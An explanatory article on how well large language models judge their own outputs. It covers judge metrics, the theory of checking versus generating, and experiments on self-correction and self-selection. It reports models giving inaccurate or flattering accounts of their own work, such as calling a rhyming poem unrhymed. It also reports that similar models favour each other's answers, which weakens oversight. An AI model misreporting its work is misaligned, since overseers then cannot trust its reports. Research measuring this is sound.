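# Self-evaluation by large language models: how well a model judges its own text, and whether stronger models judge better

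## What changes and what stays fixed when a model judges its own text

A large language model is a program that writes text one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment based on how probable it is given the preceding text. In self-evaluation, a developer gives the same program an answer it wrote and asks for a grade, a comparison or a criticism. Developers use self-evaluation to discard bad answers before anyone sees them or to trigger a second draft.

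In March 2023 the robotics researcher Eric Jang ran a small, informal test of the idea. Jang asked three chatbots (OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and Anthropic's Claude) for a poem that does not rhyme. All three wrote rhyming verse; GPT-4's first couplet paired "sky" with "sigh". Jang then asked each model whether its poem had met the assignment. GPT-4 answered that it had not, apologised and wrote a better one, although Jang still found rhymes in the third and fourth stanzas. GPT-3.5 answered that its poem had no rhyme scheme, although it began by rhyming "hill" with "still". Claude listed its poem's merits.

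A model can detect an error in its own answer and still fail to correct it. Jang had GPT-4 multiply 53,467 by 76,935, and it gave 4,114,576,045. When asked whether that was correct, it replied that it had made an error and gave 4,112,858,045, which is also wrong (the product is 4,113,483,645). The same thing happened with a river-crossing puzzle whose usual rules Jang had changed. GPT-4 replied that it had solved the familiar version instead, then proposed a new solution with the same bad first move.

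In such tests, the question itself may prompt the model to apologise. People rarely ask "is that correct?" about things they are happy with, and a model trained on human text may have picked that up. Jang checked this for arithmetic and found that when GPT-4 had correctly multiplied two numbers below 20, it did not change its answers when asked. Jang reported no matching check with a poem that really was unrhymed. Jang called the examples anecdotal and wrote that the idea needed far more measurement, but was "fairly convinced" that models criticise better than they write, partly because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. The three models are many releases out of date, so the test is mainly of historical interest, but it still raises the question of what differed inside GPT-4 between writing the poem and judging it.

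### Four things "internal state" can mean

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and they hold whatever the model has learned about rhyme. They did not change between GPT-4's poem and its apology. Anthropic keeps the weights fixed for each model identifier, though it warns that changes to the surrounding infrastructure, such as the sampling logic, can occasionally alter behaviour slightly.

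Activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from the weights and the text as it runs. It computes a new set for every token (a word or piece of a word), layer by layer, and the last layer produces the probabilities used to choose the next token.

The model caches some of these activations so that it can use information from earlier tokens when it processes later ones. OpenAI calls these cached activations key-value states, and they are the closest thing a model has to a running memory of a conversation.

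The fourth thing is the text itself, which is "state" only in a loose sense. It is the only one of the four that a user can see.

How much of this carries over from writing to judging depends on how the two are connected. A chat looks continuous to the user, but the application makes a separate call to the model for each message. A call is one request containing all the text the model is to work from, which is known as the context. OpenAI's developer guide *Conversation state* describes each request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, also re-sends the whole history with every message because, according to Anthropic's *prompt caching*, the model "doesn't remember anything between requests". Some newer interfaces store the conversation on the company's servers so that the developer doesn't have to send it again, but the model still has to work from the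 earlier text.

When Jang asked about the poem, GPT-4 received a transcript containing the original request, the poem and the new question. Only this transcript indicated that GPT-4 had written the poem. Developers can even write the assistant's earlier messages themselves, since these "don't have to come from Claude", according to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*.

The cache does not carry a private trace of the writing into the judging, at least not in any useful sense. In models of this kind, the cached activations for a token depend only on the weights and the text up to that token. If the cache has expired, the model can process the same transcript again and get the same values, apart from rounding. Caching saves time and money, and OpenAI states that it does not change how the model generates output. The second turn adds computation over the question and the reply. This computation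 can draw on the whole finished poem, including lines that did not exist when the model was writing line two.

A fresh call is one whose context holds the text to be judged but not the conversation that produced it. For example, a developer might paste the poem below an instruction such as "Check whether this poem rhymes". The words of the poem are the same, but different text precedes them, so the model computes different activations for them. It also can't reuse the old cache, because a change to any token forces it to recompute everything after that token.

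| | Later turn of the same conversation | Fresh call to the same model | Call to a newer release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | Same | Same | Different |
| Text the judge receives | The request, the answer and the new question | The answer and the grading instructions, usually with the task | Whatever the developer sends |
| Cached activations from the writing | Reusable | Not reusable, since the preceding text differs | Not reusable, even for identical text |
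| Activations behind the verdict | New | New | New |

Recent models often write hidden reasoning before they answer, but only some can still use it when they judge the answer in a later turn. Anthropic's *Thinking* lists models that keep the reasoning from all earlier turns, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and later Opus models, and older models that drop it once the user sends a new message. The older models have only the answer to judge from, which makes their situation closer to a fresh call.

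The model can also change during a conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes routers and fallbacks that switch models between turns, and the new model may then be unable to read the old one's reasoning. An experimenter who wants the same model to write and judge a text therefore has to fix the model identifier, because continuing the same conversation is not enough.

A model's verdict is a random sample, so it can change when the same model is asked again in a fresh call. But the calls share the same weights and many of the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) formed juries from several votes by one model and found that extra votes barely helped. The accuracy of the small model Qwen3-1.7B rose from 0.463 with one vote to 0.482 with five. This result is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems, because a judge that is right less than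 half the time would gain nothing from a majority vote even if its errors were independent.

### Two questions that the poem runs together

Jang's test contains two comparisons. The first compares GPT-4's verdict with GPT-4's own poem, both produced by the same weights, to see whether a model can judge better than it writes. The second compares GPT-4's verdict with GPT-3.5's, produced by different weights, to see whether a newer model judges better than an older one. The answer to one question doesn't settle the other. Every release might judge better than it writes without the newest being the best judge, or judging might improve with each release while writing improves just as fast.

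A formula from Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, helps to keep track of what an experiment varies:

$$\mathcal{E} \leftarrow P_{LLM}(x \oplus C)$$

Here $\mathcal{E}$ is the verdict, $P_{LLM}$ is the model (in effect, its weights), $x$ is the text to be judged, $C$ is the context around that text, including any dialogue history, and $\oplus$ means that the two are combined. Judging the text in a fresh call instead of the same conversation changes $C$, and switching to a new release changes $P_{LLM}$.

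Jang's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 changed both $P_{LLM}$ and $x$, since each model judged its own poem. GPT-3.5's rhymes may have been harder to notice. This seems unlikely, with "hill" and "still" in the first two lines, but the design can't rule it out. The cleaner approach is to keep the texts fixed and change the judge, as *When the Judge Changes* does with eight judges on one benchmark.

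*Variation in Verification* (2025) varied the judge and the writer separately by having 15 models judge answers from each of 15 models. It found that the writer's ability strongly affects how many wrong answers a judge catches. Stronger writers make fewer of the surface-level errors that are easy to spot. When a new model judges its own text, both the judge and the writer have changed, and the mistakes are probably subtler. The new model could therefore be a better judge than its predecessor and still catch a smaller share of its own mistakes.

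### The forms a judgement can take

The simplest form of judgment is a score, on a scale such as 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, or a yes or no. Jang's question about the poem was a yes-or-no question. A score depends on how the model interprets a number such as 7, which the developer can try to define with written criteria.

The judge can also choose between two texts, as when a model writes two drafts and then picks one. Gu and colleagues cite evidence that such choices agree with human judgement better than scores do. However, the better of two texts may still be bad, so some designs let the judge answer that both are. The order of the texts can also change the verdict. *When the Judge Changes* measured how often a judge's verdict flips when the two answers trade places on LLMBar, a benchmark of paired answers to instructions. The rate was 32% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12% to 15% for models from the Chinese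 company MiniMax.

A written critique describes a text's faults and is the most useful form of self-evaluation for revising a draft. It is also harder to grade. GPT-4's critique of its multiplication was right that there was an error but wrong about the correction, and a grader has to decide whether that counts as a success.

Finally, a model can state its confidence in an answer, for example "80%". Unlike a quality score, stated confidence is something experimenters can check against how often the model is right.

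### How to tell whether a judge is any good

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 90 right and 10 wrong, and then judges its own answers. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of the correct answers that it accepts. The true-negative rate (TNR) is the share of the wrong answers that it rejects. Accuracy is the share of all 100 verdicts that are right. Three quite different judges can have the same accuracy:

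| Judge | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | TPR | TNR | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts everything | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 100% | 0% | 90% |
| Lenient | 88 of 90 | 2 of 10 | 98% | 20% | 90% |
| Careful | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If a developer keeps only the answers that a judge accepts, the share of correct ones stays at 90% with the first judge, which is therefore useless, but rises to 92% with the lenient judge and 99% with the careful one. These differences don't show up in accuracy because most of the answers are correct and so dominate the count. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends averaging TPR and TNR instead, which gives the three judges 50%, 59% and 90%.

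The two rates also explain the purpose of Jang's arithmetic check. The rhyming poem and the wrong product were evidence only about GPT-4's TNR, so a model that apologised every time would have done just as well on them. Only the small products, which were correct, could show whether a model was apologising regardless of whether it had made a mistake.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested were lenient judges. In the study, 14 models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, and each model then judged the feedback from all 14. Measured against human experts' labels for six of the models' feedback, most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback (TPR) but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback (TNR). Accuracy hid this leniency because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with a TPR of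 96% and a TNR of 25% would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback (53.5%) but also accepted the least valid feedback (83.8%), which would put its accuracy near 82%. Anyone choosing a judge by accuracy would therefore have rejected Gemini, even though it caught the most invalid feedback. Most of the verdicts were on other models' text, so the study is better evidence about accuracy as a measure than about self-evaluation.

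Leniency also distorts the grade that a model gives itself overall. If $\theta$ is the true share of correct answers, the share $p$ that the judge accepts is, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out (with "sensitivity" for TPR and "specificity" for TNR),

$$p = \theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})$$

The first term counts the correct answers the judge accepts, and the second counts the wrong answers it accepts. The lenient judge above accepts 96 answers out of 100 when 90 are correct. A judge can also understate accuracy. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) describes a judge with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 70%. By the formula, it would accept 60% of the answers from a model that is right half the time, and only 87% from a model that is right 95% of the time, so a real improvement of 45 points would appear as 27. This is a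 problem for anyone who uses model grading to track progress across releases, unless they also measure the two rates on a sample with known answers and correct for them.

Stated confidence needs a different measure, calibration, which is how closely the confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a model assigns 80% confidence to 50 answers and 40 of them are correct, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 30 are correct, it is overconfident. A well-calibrated model can still be a poor judge of its own answers. If it is right 90% of the time and assigns 90% confidence to every answer, it is perfectly calibrated overall, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. For filtering, confidence also has to be higher on correct answers than on wrong ones. A developer can then reject answers below a cut-off, and raising the cut-off catches more wrong answers but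 also rejects more correct ones.

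## Theory: why the same model can judge better than it writes, and what limits it

GPT-4 used the same weights to write its rhyming poem and to recognise that it rhymed. The difference between its writing and its judging must therefore come from the question, the text it had to work from, or the amount of computation. Nobody had to build a special faculty for self-inspection, since models' ability to talk about themselves came as a by-product of training on everything else, as Aaronson (2026) points out in *LLMs and self-referentiality*.

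### What the judge has that the writer lacked

When writing, a model only has to choose the next token at each step. As a judge, it also produces tokens, but the important one is the verdict, whose probability depends on the request and the whole finished text.

Choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always produce the most likely complete answer. Suppose a model starts an answer with "Yes" with probability 0.6 and with "No" with probability 0.4. Three continuations are equally likely after "Yes", so each of those complete answers has a probability of 0.2. Only one continuation is possible after "No", so that complete answer has a probability of 0.4. Choosing the most likely token at each step therefore produces a "Yes" answer, which is half as likely as the "No" answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) prove in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that this method is guaranteed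 to find the most likely complete answer only when that answer has a probability above one half.

The writer also can't change a token after generating it. When GPT-4 ended a line with "sky", nothing in the poem rhymed yet, but by the end of the next line its training on verse probably made "sigh" a likely word. The judge had both words in its context from the start.

The second call can add a lot of computation. A model of this kind does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token, so when it writes several hundred tokens of checking before its verdict, far more computation goes into the verdict than went into any single word of the poem.

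But word-by-word writing doesn't explain every error. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note that people also produce one word at a time, and they trace many errors to how models are fitted to their training text. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and got three different dates, all wrong. If a model hasn't learned the date, it can't find it by rereading its answer.

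### Checking and finding

The best-known argument that judging is easier than writing comes from computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. A standard example is graph colouring, which means giving each point in a network one of a few colours so that no two linked points match. With 20 points and three colours, there are about 3.5 billion possible colourings. A program can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once, and there are at most 190 links. Nobody knows a method that quickly finds a valid colouring for every network that has one.

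Jang's multiplication is a small example of the same difference. When divided by nine, 53,467 leaves a remainder of 7 and 76,935 leaves 3, so their product must leave the same remainder as 7 × 3, which is 3. GPT-4's first answer leaves 1 and its second leaves 2. Adding up a few digits is enough to reveal both errors. Nothing suggests that GPT-4 ran this check, but the check shows how a judge could tell that a product is wrong without being able to give the right one.

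Huang and colleagues apply the argument to language models. Finding the most likely whole response to a prompt is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as graph colouring. But computing the probability of a given response is easy, since it only requires multiplying the probabilities of the response's tokens.

Kalai and colleagues offer a different kind of proof. They reason that a writer implicitly has to answer "is this valid?" about every candidate response, so writing should be at least as error-prone as classifying. For a model trained on error-free text, they show that

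$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

$\text{err}$ is the share of the model's output that is wrong, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ ("is it valid") is its error rate when it sorts an even mix of valid texts and randomly chosen errors. $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of valid texts divided by the number of wrong ones. This ratio is small for a birthday, for example, which has 364 wrong dates for each right one. $\delta$ measures miscalibration. If both $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ and $\delta$ are negligible, a model that missorts 10% of the mix will write errors at least 20% of the time.

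This result applies less directly to self-evaluation than it seems to, because the theorem compares writing with the detection of random errors, and a model's own errors are not random. The classifier in the proof accepts any text to which the model gives a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, without the model writing a verdict. The errors that a model writes most often are the ones to which it gives a high probability, so this classifier would accept them.

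Judging can even be harder than writing. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner that sees only true statements. Earlier work had shown that such a learner can always reach a point where it produces new true statements without error. The paper proves that the learner usually can't learn to tell whether a given source produces false statements. Suppose the true numbers are either all the whole numbers, including negatives, or all those above some unknown floor. A writer that has seen a few true numbers can avoid errors forever by naming larger ones. A judge can't tell whether minus one million is true, because any finite list of true numbers fits both possibilities.

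Writing is easier than judging here because the writer can choose what to say, while the judge must assess any text it is given. The proof covers learners that never see a labelled mistake. Karbasi and colleagues also show that labelled mistakes make detection possible in every case they consider. Developers do train models on examples of bad answers, so the result mainly supports that kind of training. It also shows that checking an answer is not always easier than finding one.

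### The retrieval objection

Complexity theory is about procedures that solve a problem step by step. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) argues that the theory should be irrelevant to language models to the extent that they do "approximate retrieval", meaning that they produce something close to text they have seen. If so, a check is easy for a model when its training text contains many similar checks, regardless of how short the checking procedure is.

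In one experiment, GPT-4 attempted 100 puzzles of each of several types, and every proposed solution went back to the model in a separate call for criticism. One type was Blocksworld, in which a plan has to stack toy blocks in a given order, and another was the same puzzle with the names disguised, so that an action might become "succumb" and require a condition called "pain". The disguise doesn't change how hard a plan is to find or to check. Self-criticism raised the number of solved puzzles from 40 to 55 on the ordinary version but lowered it from 4 to 0 on the disguised one.

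GPT-4's verdicts show why. In a separate count, it accepted 131 of 155 correct plans in the ordinary version but only 3 of 103 in the disguised one. It was still almost 80% accurate on the disguised plans, because most were wrong and it rejected nearly every plan. It also rejected 113 of 118 correct graph colourings, although checking one takes only a pass over the links.

This is good evidence that a short checking procedure doesn't guarantee a good judge. But self-evaluation helped in ordinary Blocksworld, and GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show that self-evaluation always fails. Experiments are needed to find out how far newer models carry out the steps of a check instead of recalling similar checks.

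The objection does not apply to one version of the complexity argument. Huang and colleagues compare finding the likeliest response with scoring a given one. This comparison concerns the model's own probabilities, so it holds whether or not the model reasons. Its weakness is that a likely response is not necessarily correct.

### Whether a model can vouch for itself

Another objection is that even if judging is easier than writing, a model's verdict is not evidence. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, define the warrant for a claim as the observations behind it plus the rules that lead from those observations to the claim. A further step adds warrant only if it brings in a new observation or a new, externally established rule, such as a verified algorithm. A database query can do this, but a model call that returns "the analysis is correct" can't,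 because it produces another generated claim of the same kind as the first. A system that files this reply as evidence is using the claim to help justify itself. In their view, a stronger judge would not solve the problem, because it would still be generating claims rather than observing anything.

Romanchuk and Bondar's theorem applies only to systems that treat every tool's output as an observation, whatever the tool does. They recommend that developers label tools by type and keep generated claims out of the evidence, which is sensible, particularly where an auditor may later ask what a decision was based on.

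The argument fails as a claim about how useful a judge is. By their definition, a model whose verdicts were right 99 times in 100 would add no warrant to anything, yet anyone who had to act on the answers would want to see those verdicts. The circularity arises when the model is used to establish its own accuracy. Someone has to measure a judge's true positive and true negative rates against answers known to be right or wrong, because the model can't establish those rates by judging its own verdicts.

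### Computation without new information

Information theory has a related objection, the data processing inequality: processing a message can't add information about whatever lies behind it. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) puts it as "you cannot know what has been forgotten before you heard about it". For a model whose prompt contains no relevant facts,

$$I(W; V) \le I(W; \theta)$$

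where $W$ stands for facts about the world, $\theta$ for the weights, $V$ for everything the model writes (verdicts included), and $I$ for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. If training left no trace of Kalai's birthday in the weights, no amount of checking will bring it out.

The inequality limits the verdict to information contained in the model's weights. Because the judge uses those weights again, its verdict can contain information that the first answer left out.

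It also measures information as an observer with unlimited computing power would. Two numbers already determine their product, so by this measure a calculator adds no information by displaying it. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, argue that for an observer with limited computing power, computation can create usable information. They point to mathematicians, who derive new results from axioms, and to AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. Their measure, epiplexity, describes how much structure a limited observer can learn from data. Their work answers the objection that self-evaluation is impossible in principle, but it doesn't predict how good a judge will be.

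Huang and colleagues turn this reply into an account of self-improvement that they call sharpening. A model has some measure of its own certainty about a response, $r_{\text{self}}$, which could be the response's probability or a grade that the model gives it. Sharpening is any process that moves the model's output towards the responses that score highest:

$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_{y} \, r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x)$$

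where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a possible response and $\hat{\pi}$ the sharpened model. The knowledge was "hidden" in the sense that the model could recognise a good response more easily than it could produce one. Some methods then train the model on the winning responses, which changes its weights. The simplest method leaves the weights alone: the model writes many responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

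Huang and colleagues tested the simple method with seven models on six tasks. They drew 50 responses to each question and kept the one the model gave the highest probability. This often did better than the usual practice of choosing the most probable token at each step. The method could work because correct responses can be more probable than incorrect ones, as they noticeably were when the small model Phi-3.5-Mini answered mathematics problems.

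Sharpening depends on two conditions that the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) states for a closely related method. The model must already give good solutions a useful amount of probability, and its confidence must correlate with correctness on the problems at hand. The first condition is largely a matter of how many drafts a developer can generate. If the best response has a probability of one in 1,000, a developer will need 1,000 drafts on average to see it once. Huang and colleagues prove that no method that only samples and scores responses can avoid this need for many samples in the worst case.

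When the second condition fails, the judge does harm. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained models with rewards based on the models' own confidence or on agreement among their own answers. With either reward, performance rose and then fell, because training amplified whatever the model already preferred, including its mistakes. Small datasets avoided this collapse. The researchers also had models verify answers on tasks where checking is easier than solving, and performance improved steadily without a collapse, though they call this evidence preliminary. Repeated training is a harsher test than a single verdict, since each round builds on the errors of the last. Still, the contrast suggests that a judge that carries out a check is more useful than one that reports how sure it is.

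### Shared mistakes

A model's confidence is a poor guide to correctness where the model has learned something false. It states the false belief when writing and, because it has the same weights, accepts it when judging. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) builds a formal argument on such shared blind spots. The argument centres on the probability that a judge accepts an answer given that the answer is wrong, which is 1 − TNR (the true negative rate). Acceptance can multiply the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/(1 − TNR). For a judge that accepts 99% of wrong answers, that factor is about 1.01, so its approval is almost no evidence that an answer is right.

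Repeated approvals from the same judge may provide no more evidence than one. If the blind spot alone determines whether the judge misses an error, the judge will miss it every time. This fits the earlier finding that extra votes by the same judge barely help.

The argument depends mainly on the assumption that the judge has no access to the truth except through the text and the shared blind spot. This assumption fails when the judge can run a program or consult a source, as the paper acknowledges, and arguably also when the judge works through a check that the writer skipped. The paper recommends a fresh call to the model as a partial remedy. This removes the reasoning that led to the error but leaves the gaps in the weights.

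Mistakes overlap heavily even between different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a legal benchmark, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

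Models' errors overlap more as the models improve. Kim and colleagues found more agreement on wrong answers among more accurate models, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Part of the trend may come from the questions, since those that the best models still miss may have one very tempting option or a mistake in the answer key. Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge free-text answers, and each gave higher marks to models whose answers and mistakes resembled its own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. A model resembles itself most, so this bias should be strongest in self-evaluation.

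Kim and colleagues simulated judges that mark an answer as correct if it matches their own. If a model judged itself this way and always gave the same answer to the same question, it would accept everything it wrote. Self-evaluation can therefore help only if judging involves something other than answering again, or if the model's answers vary between attempts.

### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. As a judge, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, which makes 63 right answers and 9 wrong ones. Of the 72 accepted answers, 87.5% are right. In general, with $\theta$ again the true share of right answers,

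$$\text{share of accepted answers that are right} = \frac{\theta \cdot \text{TPR}}{\theta \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\theta)(1-\text{TNR})}$$

This improvement of 17.5 percentage points is one form of the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's results improve when it filters them using its own judgement. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) calls a similar quantity "verifier gain".

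Now suppose the judge shares the writer's mistakes and accepts 80% of the wrong answers. It then accepts 24 wrong answers along with the same 63 right ones, and the share of accepted answers that are right drops to 72.4%. The table also includes a stronger model, which is right 90% of the time and accepts 95% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones.

| Model | Right before judging | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right among accepted | Gain | Fall in error rate |
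| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weaker | 70% | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 17.5 points | 58% |
| Weaker, with shared mistakes | 70% | 90% | 80% | 72.4% | 2.4 points | 8% |
| Stronger | 90% | 95% | 30% | 96.6% | 6.6 points | 66% |

In the second row, shared mistakes make the filter almost useless, even though the judge still recognises 90% of right answers. The developer also loses seven right answers. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* found that self-verification doesn't always help, and that a judge from a different model family often helps more. Experimenters have directly measured how many of its own errors a real model accepts.

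The stronger model gains fewer points than the weaker one because it had only 10 points to gain, but it removes a larger share of its errors. Its error rate falls by 66%, from 10% to 3.4%, while the weaker model's falls by 58%, from 30% to 12.5%. Researchers who measure how the gap changes with model size have to choose between counting points gained and counting the share of errors removed, because the two measures lead to opposite conclusions about whether self-evaluation matters more for the stronger model.

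Neither scale measures the quality of the judge alone. Both models catch exactly 70% of their wrong answers. If the stronger model judged with the weaker one's rates (90% and 30%), its error rate would still fall by 64%. Most of its advantage therefore comes from being the better writer. More of its answers are right to begin with, so wrong answers make up a smaller share of those it accepts.

Assuming that the stronger model accepts only 30% of its wrong answers is also generous, because stronger writers make subtler mistakes. If it accepted 60% of them, 93.4% of the answers it accepted would be right, and the error rate would fall by only 34%.

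All of these figures cover only the questions whose answers the judge accepted. A developer might instead have the weaker model retry each question until the judge accepts an answer. If the model has a 70% chance of being right on every question, 87.5% of the final answers will be correct, and each question will take about 1.4 drafts on average. But if the model always gets the same 70 of 100 questions right and the other 30 wrong, and each wrong answer has a 30% chance of acceptance, the judge will eventually accept a wrong answer to all 30, and accuracy will still be 70% despite the extra drafts.

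## Experiments in which one model both answers and judges

The worked example used made-up acceptance rates. To measure real ones, experimenters have a model answer questions with known answers and then have it judge what it wrote.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test from Anthropic. The researchers gave four models trivia questions, arithmetic, school maths problems and programming tasks. The models had between 800 million and 52 billion weights and had been trained only to continue text, not to chat. The researchers then put each answer into a second prompt, which asked the model whether the proposed answer was "(A) True" or "(B) False". They called the probability that the model assigned to "(A)" P(True).

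When the largest model gave one of its answers a P(True) above 50%, that answer was far more likely to be right than its answers in general. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the calibration of P(True) more than it improved how well P(True) separated right answers from wrong ones.

The models also judged short answers better after seeing five of their own attempts. In the paper's example, the model has to judge whether "James Monroe" correctly names the third US president. Its five attempts are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. Jefferson appears twice, which is a clue that Monroe is wrong. Seeing several attempts helped less with programs and worked maths solutions. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) found a similar effect in nine later models. They were often overconfident about factual questions, and adding alternative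 answers to the prompt cut their calibration error by up to 90%.

The models still found it hard to judge their own answers. Without worked examples, P(True), the probability a model assigned to an answer being correct, stayed near 50% for typical answers. Whichever model did the judging, it was easier to sort right answers from wrong ones when they came from smaller models. This may have more to do with small models making cruder mistakes than with whether a model was judging its own answers.

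Kadavath and colleagues also found that the models were better at ranking options than at rejecting all of them. When they replaced the last option in a multiple-choice test with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, because the models rarely chose that option even when it was right. This is a problem for self-evaluation, since all of a model's attempts may be wrong.

### Revising an answer without outside help

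P(True) only sorts answers, whereas in *SELF-REFINE*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had models use their own criticism to revise them. The model writes a draft, then criticises and rewrites it up to four times, with the criticism in its context. In one example, the model had to turn a hostile hotel review into a positive one. Its first draft called the hotel "worth considering". The model criticised that phrase as ambivalent, and its second draft called the hotel "the perfect place for you".

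The largest gains came in open-ended writing. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred the revised reviews to the unrevised ones 84.7% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the score rose only from 71.3% to 76.2%.

Later work did not confirm even that gain. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023; not the group that studied sharpening) had models answer a question, review the answer and answer again. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. For the third column, the researchers used the answer key to send back only the wrong answers. For the last, the model reviewed every answer twice and chose what to change without the key.

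| Model and test | First answer | Revised only if wrong | Revised without outside help |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |

The wording of the review prompt probably contributed to GPT-3.5's sharp drop on CommonSenseQA. The prompt told the model to "find problems with your answer", which implies that there are some. Jang's arithmetic check had guarded against this implication. Wording also mattered for Meta's Llama 2. Its GSM8K score of 62.0% fell to 43.5% after one review when the prompt asked for "any serious problems", but only to 58.0% when the prompt asked it to verify the answer and explain.

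The evidence of harm is weaker for the stronger models, which answered only 200 questions per test. GPT-4 got 13 fewer questions right on GSM8K. GPT-4-Turbo, a newer version, got one to seven fewer right after one review, depending on the wording of the prompt. Still, no model improved with any of the prompts.

Extra computation did help when the researchers used it to generate several answers and take a majority vote. A version of GPT-3.5 scored 76.7% on GSM8K with one answer, 82.5% with a vote over three answers, and 88.2% with a vote over nine. When copies of the model debated the answer instead, nine responses raised the score only to 83.0%.

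### Why the early results conflict

The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) traces many early successes in self-correction to two features of the studies' design. One is that some studies used the answer key to decide when to stop revising, so the model retried only its wrong answers. This can't lower its score, and on a multiple-choice test even guessing will raise it.

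Other studies used a weak first prompt. One of the *SELF-REFINE* tasks was to write a passage using 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt didn't make clear that all the words had to appear, but the critique step checked for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues repeated the task, revision raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. After they added an instruction to the first prompt to include all the words, the first drafts used 81.8% of them, and revision lowered that to 75.1%. Kamoi and colleagues found the same weakness in work on removing harmful content, where the first prompt didn't include a request for a harmless draft.

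They conclude that, up to May 2024, no major study had shown models improving their best first answers through their own criticism, except on unusually suitable tasks. Comparing against the best first answer is a strict standard, suited to testing whether judging adds anything that writing lacked. A critique can still help someone who wants a better draft by supplying an instruction they didn't know to include.

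### Choosing among its own candidates

A revision can fail because the model misjudged its first answer or because it wrote a bad second one. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the second possibility by having models choose between answers instead of rewriting them. A model writes several candidate answers to a question. Its writing score is the accuracy of a candidate picked at random, and its judging score is the accuracy of the candidate the model picks after seeing them all. Since both scores draw on the same candidates, the difference between them measures only the model's ability to choose.

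They tested 14 models on maths, trivia, truthfulness and following instructions. In all but two comparisons, the candidate the model chose was not reliably better than one picked at random. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, first for the random candidate and then for the chosen one.

| Model | School maths (GSM8K) | Trivia (TriviaQA) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 9.2 → 8.6 | 37.1 → 20.2 |
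| LLaMA-2 70B-Chat | 42.5 → 36.6 | 47.8 → 46.2 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 75.3 → 76.4 | 67.1 → 69.2 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 93.6 → 94.3 | 79.9 → 80.1 |

The weaker models often did worse than chance, while the strongest ones mostly gained a little. Only two of the gains were reliable, one of which was GPT-3.5-turbo's two-point gain on trivia. Giving the LLaMA-2 chat models more worked examples and having them write out their reasoning made little difference.

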